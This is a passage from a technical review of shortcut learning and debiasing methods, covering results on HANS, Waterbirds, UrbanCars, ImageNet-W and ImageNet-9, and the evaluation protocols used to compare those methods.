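Their results on PAWS, the test of questions with reordered words, support the worry that debiasing can replace one bias with another. The bias product raised accuracy on pairs with different meanings from 9.8% to 49.9%, but lowered it on true paraphrases from 96.9% to 71.0%. Confidence regularisation changed both figures much less, to 19.8% and 91.0%.

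### Larger models gain as much without debiasing

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary pre-trained models on MNLI for up to 20 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of the usual three or four. BERT's MNLI accuracy levelled off after about three epochs, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, compared more model sizes and trained most of them with both a widely used library and their own code. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained on about ten times as much text, and ALBERT reuses the same weights in several layers.

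| Model (millions of weights) | HANS, Tu and colleagues | HANS, Bhargava and colleagues, library | HANS, Bhargava and colleagues, own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-medium (42) | – | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| BERT-base (110) | 62.5% | 54.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT-large (340) | 71.4% | 72.0% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa-base (125) | 74.1% | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| RoBERTa-large (355) | 77.1% | 80.0% | 82.1% |
| ALBERT-base (11) | – | 66.6% | 69.2% |

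Most debiasing papers use BERT-base, and the choice of training program alone changed its average HANS score from 54% to 69%, while its MNLI accuracy stayed at about 84%. The higher score, an average over 16 runs, equals the best debiased scores from Clark and colleagues and from Utama and colleagues. Bhargava and colleagues also found that published scores for plain BERT-base ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%. A debiasing gain therefore means little unless the standard model was trained with the same code for as long, and HANS scores from different papers can't safely be compared.

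Switching from BERT-base to RoBERTa-large brought a larger gain than any debiasing method in these two studies, and also raised MNLI accuracy. Model size doesn't fully explain the gain, because ALBERT-base has a tenth of BERT-base's weights and does at least as well. The benefit also depends on the test. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa-large beat BERT-base by almost 15 points on HANS but by only about three on PAWS, where RoBERTa-large scored 39.5%.

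A model can score better on HANS and still prefer "entailment". Bhargava and colleagues took MNLI pairs on which their trained models had low confidence and randomly misspelled some of the words. RoBERTa-base's accuracy rose by 12 to 20 points on entailed pairs and fell by 8 to 18 on contradictions, apparently because it still defaulted to "entailment" when unsure. A model relying on overlap might be expected to answer "entailment" less often, since the misspellings reduce the exact overlap between the sentences.

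### Does a debiased model still encode the overlap?

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, looked inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell from BERT's internal representation of a sentence pair whether every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. A second probe did the same for subsequences. Their main measure was

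compression = bits needed to send the probe's labels by guessing ÷ bits needed with the probe's help

The easier it is for the probe to extract the information, the higher the compression. They averaged each result over five training runs.

| BERT trained on MNLI | Compression, overlap | Accuracy, non-entailed overlap pairs | Compression, subsequence | Accuracy, non-entailed subsequence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
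| Standard training | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts | 4.0 | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

(Debiased focal loss, like reweighting, gives less weight to examples that a weak model solves. The version shown uses a very small BERT as the weak model.)

Every debiased model trained on MNLI encoded the overlap more accessibly than the standard one. The correlation between compression and HANS improvement is weak evidence by itself. On MNLI it was 0.36 for one probe and 0.63 for the other, and with only eight models, neither was statistically significant. A more direct experiment varied only the strength of debiased focal loss and found that the overlap became easier to extract as debiasing got stronger.

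A model can't treat overlapping pairs with extra caution unless it detects the overlap, so learning to resist a shortcut may require encoding it better. Mendelson and Belinkov say that this stronger encoding isn't necessarily bad. But their result shows that a high HANS score doesn't mean the model has discarded the cue. The information remains available, and later fine-tuning could bring the shortcut back.

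### Should a test like HANS be the main yardstick?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that the move to adversarial and out-of-distribution test sets guarantees low scores without measuring the ability that researchers care about. They accept that models with excellent benchmark scores fail simple tests, and cite HANS as evidence. In their view, a good benchmark should cover the full range of language that the task involves, so that a higher score on it predicts a higher score on any other fair test of the same task. It should also have reliable labels, enough examples to detect small improvements, and some way to discourage socially harmful biases.

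Much of their criticism concerns adversarial filtering, which keeps only the examples that a particular model gets wrong. They write that collecting such examples is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A new model can do well on the filtered set just by making different mistakes from the old one, and filtering removes whatever the old model already handled correctly. This objection doesn't apply to HANS, because its designers started from three hypotheses and included pairs for which the heuristics give the right answer.

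The point about coverage does apply to HANS. Bowman and Dahl warn that experts who write their own examples will favour the phenomena they already study, so the examples help to diagnose a particular failure but are a poor guide to overall progress. HANS has 30,000 pairs but only thirty templates, so its size is little evidence of how well a result extends to other sentences. Reweighting and Learned-Mixin +H rank in opposite orders on HANS and VQA-CP, which illustrates the danger of choosing a method by one such test.

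The best reply comes from the 100 BERT runs. McCoy and colleagues point out that all the runs looked alike in-distribution, so only the out-of-distribution test revealed how differently they had learned syntax. Better in-distribution data would not fully solve this. If the benchmark's designers added many more overlap counterexamples to the test, they would have to add the same proportion to the training set, and the models would learn from them. Such a benchmark could show whether a model handles these sentences after training on many of them, but not what it does when training offers little guidance. HANS tests the latter for a narrow set of sentences. Bowman and Dahl allow for that kind of diagnosis, and their objection to using it to rank systems still holds.

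### Large language models on HANS

The original HANS experiment used models fine-tuned on MNLI, where word overlap between the two sentences is linked to entailment. A large language model can instead attempt the task from a written instruction. Its failures can't be interpreted the same way, because nobody knows whether its training data contained the same link.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested such models on 3,000 HANS pairs for each heuristic, as part of a collection called Shortcut Suite. The prompt gave the premise and hypothesis and asked whether the hypothesis was true given the premise, false, or impossible to determine. One version asked only for the answer, and another asked the model to reason step by step first. Two further versions added three solved examples from MNLI, with or without written reasoning. These are the scores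 with the plain instruction and no examples, rounded to whole percentages:

| Model | MNLI | Overlap: entailed / not | Subsequence: entailed / not | Constituent: entailed / not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86% | 97% / 100% | 96% / 74% | 97% / 80% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76% | 81% / 98% | 89% / 49% | 78% / 47% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 75% | 94% / 97% | 100% / 40% | 84% / 11% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 57% | 70% / 84% | 59% / 58% | 68% / 40% |
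| LLaMA2-13B | 54% | 99% / 42% | 100% / 6% | 96% / 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 54% / 96% | 58% / 74% | 49% / 76% |

GPT-4 averages about 90% over the six parts, well above the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. The strongest models had largely solved the lexical overlap pairs, on which the BERT runs varied most, but not the subsequence or constituent pairs. LLaMA2-13B's pattern resembles BERT's, but Mistral-7B instead rejects many valid inferences, so its errors don't suggest the HANS shortcut. These models are now several generations old, and the figures show what models could do in 2024.

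The prompt could matter as much as the model. Adding three MNLI examples cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 83.8% to 38.7% on non-entailed overlap pairs and from 40.2% to 9.3% on non-entailed constituent pairs, while its accuracy on entailed pairs rose above 90%. With examples from the shortcut datasets, it scored 90.3% and 35.0% on those two non-entailed parts. Yuan and colleagues describe this as still worse than giving no examples, which is true of two of the three non-entailed parts. But average accuracy over all six parts was 72%, compared with 63% with no examples and 59% with MNLI examples.

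Step-by-step reasoning helped most models, but not uniformly. It raised GPT-4's accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs from 80.0% to 94.0% but lowered it on non-entailed subsequence pairs from 73.5% to 61.3%. Models can also repeat the shortcut in their written reasoning. Given "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro explained that "the professor recommended the bankers" merely repeated the same idea.

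Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts unless the prompt asks for reasoning. The three LLaMA2 models follow that pattern when the prompt includes MNLI examples. Without examples, the 13-billion-parameter model is the most biased towards entailment, and the 70-billion-parameter model is less biased than the smallest on two of the three heuristics. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) reports that, with eight MNLI examples in the prompt, use of syntax again varied between models, and those pre-trained on computer code generalised better. The paper also cites an earlier comparison in which GPT-3 and the much smaller RoBERTa did about equally well on HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI.

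### When the model may have trained on the test

HANS has been public since 2019, along with its labels and templates, and many papers reprint its sentences with the correct answers. A language model trained on web text may have seen them. Tu and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on HANS pairs soon reach 100%, so a model could get a perfect score through exposure without learning to ignore word overlap in general. Removing exact copies of the test from the training data would not rule this out, because the same templates can generate many new sentences with different words.

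A better check is to test on constructions that HANS does not contain. The HANS paper did this with comparative sentences after training BERT on HANS-like pairs. For a language model, researchers could write new templates, confirm with human readers that they are about as hard as the old ones, and compare the model's scores on the two sets. A much lower score on the new templates would suggest that the model was familiar with HANS.

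Seeing a test with its correct answers should normally raise a model's score, so possible exposure to HANS casts less doubt on low scores than on high ones. GPT-4 scored 61% to 74% on non-entailed subsequence pairs, depending on the prompt, and 100% on overlap pairs. The subsequence scores are easier to interpret because they show a weakness that remained despite any exposure to HANS.

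## Waterbirds and UrbanCars: objects pasted onto misleading backgrounds

HANS tests for a shortcut that models may have learned from MNLI, an existing dataset. The image benchmark Waterbirds comes with its own training set, so its designers could choose how strong the shortcut would be. A model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the misleading cue is the background.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut the birds out of a collection of photographs of 200 species. They pasted them onto scenes from another collection: an ocean or natural lake for water, and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, which gives four groups of very different sizes:

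| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

A model that used only the background could classify 95% of these images correctly. Land is the more informative background. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so 98% of the birds on land are landbirds, but only 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds.

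In the validation set (1,199 images) and the test set (5,794), half of the landbirds are on land and half on water, and the same is true of the waterbirds, so the background no longer predicts the type of bird. Landbirds are still about three times as common as waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds because a test set with the training proportions would contain too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them.

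The label depends only on the species. Seabirds such as albatrosses, gulls and terns count as waterbirds, as do mallards, grebes and a few others, and every other species is a landbird. The released files reportedly label some land species as waterbirds, contrary to this rule. A species has about 29 test images, half of them on land, and the group of waterbirds on land has about 640. If the reports are right, one mislabelled species would lower the accuracy on that group by about two points for a model that recognises landbirds correctly, unless it had learned the wrong label in training. The background labels are also imperfect, since some scenes show both land and water.

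### Average and worst-group accuracy

Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Just Train Twice*, trained an image network on Waterbirds in the standard way and measured its test accuracy on each group. It was 99.3% for landbirds on land, 73.3% for landbirds on water, 72.6% for waterbirds on land and 96.3% for waterbirds on water. The worst-group accuracy is therefore 72.6%. The average that papers report weights each group by its share of the training set:

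average = 0.730 × 99.3 + 0.038 × 73.3 + 0.012 × 72.6 + 0.220 × 96.3 = 97.3%

Unweighted accuracy on the test set would be about 86%, because half of the test birds are on the unusual background. That figure mostly reflects the proportions the designers chose. The reweighted average is used as the in-distribution score instead, but errors on the rarest group barely change it. A model that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose only 1.2 points.

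### Group DRO: training on the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to study group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a debiasing method that minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss:

min over models of max over groups g of [average loss on group g]

The method needs the group of every training image. It gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and updates the network on the weighted loss:

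new weight of g ∝ old weight of g × exp(η × loss on g)

Here η sets how fast the weights change, and the new weights are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the weights start equal and the losses are 0.05 for landbirds on land, 0.8 for landbirds on water, 1.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.15 for waterbirds on water. With η = 1, which is far larger than anyone would use, one step changes the weights to 15%, 31%, 38% and 16% respectively. The 56 waterbirds on land would then have more influence than the 3,498 landbirds on land.

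A large network can defeat the method by memorising the training images. Once the loss is close to zero on every group, the worst group has nothing left to improve. With default settings, both standard training and group DRO reached 100% training accuracy on all four groups. Group DRO scored 76.9% on the worst test group and standard training 60.0%. (Sagawa and colleagues describe the two as similar, which fits their face dataset, where both scored 41.1%, better than it fits Waterbirds.)

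They therefore kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping after one pass through the data. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% and 86.0%, respectively, with group DRO, but fell to 21.3% and 6.7% with standard training. When a network can't fit every example, standard training fits the common groups at the expense of the rare ones.

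Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. Under the strong penalty, the smallest group lost 15.4% and the largest 1.0%. Sagawa and colleagues added a term to each group's loss to compensate:

adjusted loss on g = average loss on g + C / √(number of training images in g)

With C = 2, the value that worked best in validation, the term is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%.

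### Last-layer retraining

The last layer of an image classifier combines features from earlier layers into a score for each label. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether networks given standard training fail to learn what a waterbird looks like, or learn it but give the background too much weight in the last layer. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested each one on the usual images and on birds on a plain grey background.

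| Training images | Worst group, usual test | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background agrees with label in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background agrees with label in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background agrees with label in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The networks recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost equally well, even when the background had always matched the bird in training. The information about the bird was therefore available, but the backgrounds interfered with its use.

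The network in the last row, trained only on grey backgrounds, couldn't have learned from Waterbirds that water goes with waterbirds, yet it did about as badly on the usual test as the network trained on misleading backgrounds. It may have learned the association from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which all these networks first trained. Or it may have handled cluttered scenes poorly after training on grey backgrounds. A worst-group score near 75% is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model learned a shortcut from the Waterbirds training set. The comparison with the first row, where only the correlation changes, is much better evidence.

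Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the features and replaces the last layer:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way.
2. Discard the last layer.
3. Take a held-out set with equal numbers from each group, and fit a new last layer to it by logistic regression, with a penalty that drops unhelpful features.
4. Repeat the third step ten times with different random selections, and average the resulting weights.

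On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while the average fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure to find out what group DRO changes. Before last-layer retraining, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO. Afterwards it was 91.1% and 90%. If group DRO had learned better features, it should have kept its lead, so its advantage seems to lie mostly in the last layer. But Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks can discard important features before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by fitting the new classifier to features from all layers.

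### How the protocol changes the ranking

The methods in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison don't all use the same information:

| Method | Groups known in training set | Groups known in validation set | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | No | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Just Train Twice (JTT) | No | For tuning | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Equal-sized groups (SUBG) | Yes | For tuning | 89.1% | – |
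| Group DRO | Yes | For tuning | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | No | For tuning and training | 92.9% | 94.2% |

JTT, the method from *Just Train Twice*, trains a network briefly, collects the training images it gets wrong, and trains a second network on data in which those images appear many times. On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. JTT doesn't need group labels for training, but it needed them for validation because Liu and colleagues tuned every method, including standard training, by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

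The validation set is also unusually helpful because it has the test set's even mix of backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues chose this mix to compare methods with stable settings, and they warn that a validation set split off from ordinary training data won't have it. The person tuning the method therefore sees the shift in advance, a practice that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject. Last-layer retraining goes further and fits part of the model to these images. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should use them to improve the model, not just to tune it. That is sensible advice for a practitioner, but using the labels this way makes the comparison between 92.9% and 91.4% uneven.

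The baseline varies even more than the methods. The next table lists scores for standard training and group DRO, all with a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pre-trained on ImageNet:

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Standard training | Group DRO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, one pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% | 79.3 |
| Sagawa and colleagues, strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 63.3 |
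| Sagawa and colleagues, default settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 16.9 |
| Sagawa and colleagues, best settings found | 63.7% | 91.4% | 27.7 |
| Izmailov and colleagues | 68.8% | 90.6% | 21.8 |
| Joshi and colleagues | 80.1% | 85.7% | 5.6 |

The last row comes from *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* by Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), who trained over 5,000 models on five datasets. For each method, they drew 16 random combinations of settings, kept the three with the best worst-group validation accuracy, and ran each of those with three random seeds. With the same amount of tuning for every method, group DRO's lead over standard training shrank to less than six points. They also report that a poor choice of settings can lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70 points, even within sensible ranges.

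In that study, equal sampling, which draws training batches with equal numbers from each group, scored 88.1% on Waterbirds, 2.4 points more than group DRO. Joshi and colleagues say equal sampling beats group DRO on all their datasets, but their results for CelebA, a celebrity-face dataset, show group DRO slightly ahead, by 89.4% to 88.6%. Sagawa and colleagues had earlier found group DRO ahead on Waterbirds, by 91.4% to 88.0%. On MNLI, where their cue was negation words, equal sampling scored below standard training, while group DRO gained 11 points.

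Pre-training can matter more than the debiasing method. Izmailov and colleagues took a pre-trained ResNet-50 whose features had not been trained on Waterbirds, fitted a new last layer on the validation images, and got 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. When they fine-tuned the features on the Waterbirds training set before fitting the last layer, accuracy rose only to 92.9%. A larger network, ConvNeXt Large, had been pre-trained on a bigger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species. Fine-tuning its features on Waterbirds raised its accuracy only from 94% to 94.3%. A ResNet-50 that started from random weights reached 56% after last-layer retraining. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds shouldn't be a primary measure of how well a method learns features.

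### Does Waterbirds still separate methods?

Waterbirds can still be used to tell a weak method from a strong one. JTT and SPARE both infer the groups, but in Joshi and colleagues' study JTT scored 83.1% on the worst group and SPARE scored 91.6%. The benchmark is less reliable for ranking the strongest methods. SPARE, last-layer retraining and PDE scored within 1.3 points of one another, and with about 640 images in the worst group, sampling error alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.1 points.

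Scores above 95% are also possible without a new debiasing method. Izmailov and colleagues reached 97.2% by combining standard training, last-layer retraining and a ConvNeXt model with further ImageNet training. A result from 2025 or 2026 is therefore weak evidence for a debiasing method unless the paper compares methods on the same pre-trained network.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) describes a method that edits training images to vary a suspected shortcut, and reports that on both Waterbirds and UrbanCars it beat every baseline that uses group labels. For that result, the method could choose from a library of edits that matched the benchmarks' shortcuts, such as replacing the background. When it had to generate its own edits, it beat standard training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with the library.

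### UrbanCars: two shortcuts in one image

Waterbirds can't show what a method does to a shortcut it isn't aimed at. Li, Evtimov and colleagues, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars to find out. A model must tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each image shows a car on an urban or country background, with an object pasted to its right, for instance a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background agrees with the car in 95% of cases and so does the object, independently of each other. The combinations therefore have these shares:

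both agree: 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%

only one disagrees: 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% for each cue

both disagree: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

Only about 20 of the roughly 8,000 training images have both a background and an object that don't match the car. The test set contains all eight combinations of car, background and object in equal numbers.

Worst-group accuracy would mostly reflect the images where both cues mislead, so Li and colleagues report three gaps. Each is the accuracy on one kind of image minus the in-distribution accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training data, as on Waterbirds. The background gap uses images where only the background is unusual, the object gap uses images where only the object is unusual, and the joint gap uses images where both are. Under standard training, in-distribution accuracy was 97.6% and the gaps were −15.3, −11.2 and −69.2 points, respectively.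 The joint gap was far larger than the other two combined because one cue can make up for the other as long as it agrees with the car.

### Does reducing one shortcut strengthen another?

Li and colleagues gave several methods the labels for only one of the two cues. The gap for that cue shrank each time, while the gap for the other grew. They call this the Whac-A-Mole problem. Besides group DRO and last-layer retraining, the table includes SUBG, which cuts all groups to equal size, and domain-independent training (DI).

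| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap | Average cost of the unlabelled cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Background labels only* | | | | | |
| Standard training | 97.8% | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 | 33 |
| Group DRO | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 | 41 |
| DI | 94.7% | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 | 28 |
| SUBG | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 | 38 |
| Last-layer retraining | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 | 32 |
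| *Object labels only* | | | | | |
| Standard training | 97.6% | −15.4 | −11.0 | −68.8 | 37 |
| Group DRO | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 | 44 |
| DI | 94.2% | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 | 38 |
| SUBG | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 | 64 |
| Last-layer retraining | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 | 39 |

(Standard training doesn't use the labels to train, only to choose when to stop.)

The last column, calculated from the other four, is the number of points a model loses when the unlabelled cue becomes misleading, averaged over images where the labelled cue agrees with the car and images where it doesn't. These losses are less alarming than the gaps. With background labels, SUBG more than tripled the object gap, from 11.3 to 36.4 points, but the average loss from a misleading object rose only from 33 to 38 points, and under DI it fell to 28. The clear exception is SUBG with object labels, where the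 average loss from a misleading background rose from 37 to 64 points. SUBG discards about nine-tenths of the training images in this setting, which may leave too few for the model to learn the cars well.

Alavi's theory explains how a gap can grow when the model relies on the cue no more than before. In a simplified linear model, every cue has a fixed strength, and so does the real feature, here the car. The strengths of the cues that agree with the label count for the right answer, and those of the cues that disagree count against it:

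margin = strength of real feature + strengths of agreeing cues − strengths of disagreeing cues

The model is right when the margin is above zero. Debiasing removes a cue from the sum and leaves the other strengths as they were. Suppose the car has strength 1, the background 1.5 and the object 1.2:

| Image | Margin before | Margin after removing the background cue |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree | 3.7 | 2.2 |
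| Only the background disagrees | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Only the object disagrees | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Both disagree | −1.7 | −0.2 |

Images where only the object disagrees go from right to wrong, even though the object's strength is still 1.2. They had been right only because the background helped. The smallest margin, however, has improved from −1.7 to −0.2. Alavi proves that in this model, debiasing that covers more of the shortcuts can't lower worst-group accuracy, though particular groups can get worse.

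Li and colleagues' results agree with this in two ways. Accuracy on images where both cues mislead rose under all eight combinations of method and labels, for example from 29% to 57% for SUBG with background labels. DI and SUBG removed the labelled cue almost completely, and with these methods the gap for the other cue was nearly the same as the joint gap, like the two −0.2 margins in the example. The theory doesn't cover cases such as SUBG with object labels, where a method makes the model worse at recognising the cars.

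Alavi tested the theory by fitting logistic regression to data from the simplified model. The theory correctly predicted the direction of 99.4% of the accuracy changes. When the edits covered half of the training examples, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred, so weaker debiasing may cause no Whac-A-Mole effect. Alavi also reports that accuracy changed in the predicted directions in deep networks trained on images with several planted shortcuts.

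Methods that guess the groups have another problem when there are two shortcuts. Li and colleagues found that after one pass through the UrbanCars training data, a network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of cases and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. JTT uses such a network's errors to find unusual images, so its result depends on when that network stops training. Going from one pass to two changed JTT's background gap from −8.1 to −23.3 and its object gap from −13.3 to −5.3, reversing which shortcut it reduced.

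Joshi and colleagues found a related weakness with a single shortcut. They made two versions of a dataset, one using a single kind of object for each cue and the other using three kinds, which a network takes longer to learn. JTT scored 63.5% on the worst group with the quickly learned cue and 55.8% with the slower one. Sampling equally from known groups did better with the slower cue, scoring 69.9% compared with 64.4%.

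When Li and colleagues gave the methods labels for both shortcuts, DI's gaps nearly disappeared, but its in-distribution accuracy was only 89.0%, and SUBG's fell to 71.1%. Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several last layers on differently altered images and combines them according to the kind of change it detects in a test image. Its in-distribution accuracy was 96.7%, with gaps of −2.1, −2.7 and −5.9 points. It doesn't need labels for individual images, but its designers must know both shortcuts and how to alter them.

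### Removing shortcuts from a large model's features

Large pre-trained models have made it common to leave the network unchanged and adjust only its output. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested such methods on UrbanCars with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. One of them, PRISM, uses a language model to identify attributes that might mislead a classifier, then removes the matching directions from CLIP's image features.

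A linear classifier scored 38.71% on the worst of the eight groups using the original features, and 3.23% after PRISM's correction. The language model had no information suggesting that the pasted object was a shortcut, so Mertia and colleagues also gave PRISM descriptions of both shortcuts. This raised the score to 17.74%, less than half the score without debiasing.

They describe this as another case of Whac-A-Mole, because the directions for background and object overlap and removing one leaves part of the other behind. The scores are at least as much evidence of general damage. With PRISM's own guesses, overall accuracy fell from 81.18% to 61.49%, and worst-group accuracy roughly halved whether the groups were defined by background alone or by object alone, so neither shortcut became less harmful. The worst-group scores are all multiples of 1/62, which suggests only 62 test images per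 group. A difference of a few points would mean nothing with so few images, but these differences are much larger. Another method in the comparison reached a worst-group accuracy of 61.29%, so adjusting frozen features can work even with two shortcuts.

### ImageNet-W: a watermark that suggests cardboard boxes

UrbanCars is artificial, so Li and colleagues also looked for several shortcuts in ImageNet. They noticed that many training photographs in its "carton" class have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory, but none in the validation set do. Their test set, ImageNet-W, adds a transparent watermark to every validation image. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut", since the presence of a watermark seemed to matter more than its wording.

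The ImageNet-W gap is the change in accuracy over all 1,000 classes, and the carton gap is the change on cartons alone, where the watermark should help. A standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4% overall and gained 40 points on cartons. Li and colleagues tested about 20 models, and the average changes were −10.7 points overall and +26.7 on cartons. CLIP, which had no training on ImageNet, lost 4.4 points overall and gained 12 on cartons. The researchers also found similar watermarks on carton images in LAION, a public web collection used to train some versions of CLIP.

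The carton gap is the clearer evidence of a shortcut, because a watermark that only made images harder to recognise wouldn't raise accuracy on cartons. The overall drop in accuracy reflects both the shortcut and the harder images. For the ResNet-50, the watermark raised the average probability of "carton" by about 7.6 points but lowered accuracy by 26.7 points, so much of that drop probably comes from the watermark making images harder to recognise.

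The Whac-A-Mole effect is harder to establish on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Li and colleagues compared how methods handled watermarks, texture and backgrounds, using ImageNet-9 to test backgrounds. Training on images with altered textures reduced the texture gap from 69.4 to 64.0 points but increased the carton gap, which measures reliance on watermarks, from 30 to 36. However, ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a six-point increase amounts to three images. Several of the other increases they list amount to a single carton image, or to a few tenths of a point on backgrounds.

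Some of the differences between pre-trained models are larger. When Li and colleagues took SWAG, a model pre-trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, and trained only a new last layer for ImageNet, its background gap was 10.4 points. The same architecture with standard training had a gap of 5.4 points. Fine-tuning the whole SWAG network reduced its gap to 4.4 points.

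## ImageNet-9 and CounterAnimal: how far image classifiers rely on backgrounds

Waterbirds and UrbanCars were built with a chosen correlation between background and label. Nobody chooses that correlation in ordinary photographs, so it isn't obvious how much a classifier trained on them relies on backgrounds. To find out, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-9, described in *Noise or Signal*, by separating the objects in ImageNet photographs from their backgrounds and recombining them.

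ImageNet has 1,000 narrow classes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Xiao and colleagues merged 370 of them into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They needed broad classes to have enough images in each, because they could use only photographs with a bounding box (a rectangle marking the object's location), which many ImageNet photographs lack. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. A larger training set, IN-9L, includes the photographs without boxes and is about four times the size.

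For some versions, they blanked out the whole rectangle. For others, they used GrabCut, an algorithm that traces the object's outline. They then checked the test images by hand and removed those where the outline was badly wrong or kept much of the old background.

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle covered with a repeated strip of background | Unchanged |
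| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From another image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class in the list |

They avoided filling the hole with an image generator because it might bring back the missing object. For example, a generator could have learned that a gap in a flower should most likely be filled with an insect.

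### The background gap

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gets 96.2% of the original photographs right and 76.3% of the Mixed-Rand images. It would be easy to blame the random backgrounds for the whole loss of 19.9 points. But the same network gets only 82.3% on Mixed-Same, where the background still suggests the right class, so 13.9 of those points disappear before the background becomes misleading. Rough edges around the pasted object could account for much of that loss. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure reliance on backgrounds by comparing two sets of pasted images:

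background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

For this network the gap is 6.0 points. It probably understates the effect a little. The classes are so broad that a seabird pasted into a forest can count as Mixed-Same, and about one Mixed-Rand background in nine comes from the right class by chance. (Bell and colleagues also found that a variant of ImageNet-9 fails their validity checks.)

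The gap says nothing about overall accuracy, and a model that guessed at random would have a gap of zero. Here are the scores behind it for five ResNet-50 networks that differ in their training data:

| Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap | Only-BG-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, all classes | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 17.8% |
| IN-9L | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 | 43.6% |
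| ImageNet-9, original images | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 | 40.5% |
| ImageNet-9, Mixed-Same | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 23.0 | 41.6% |
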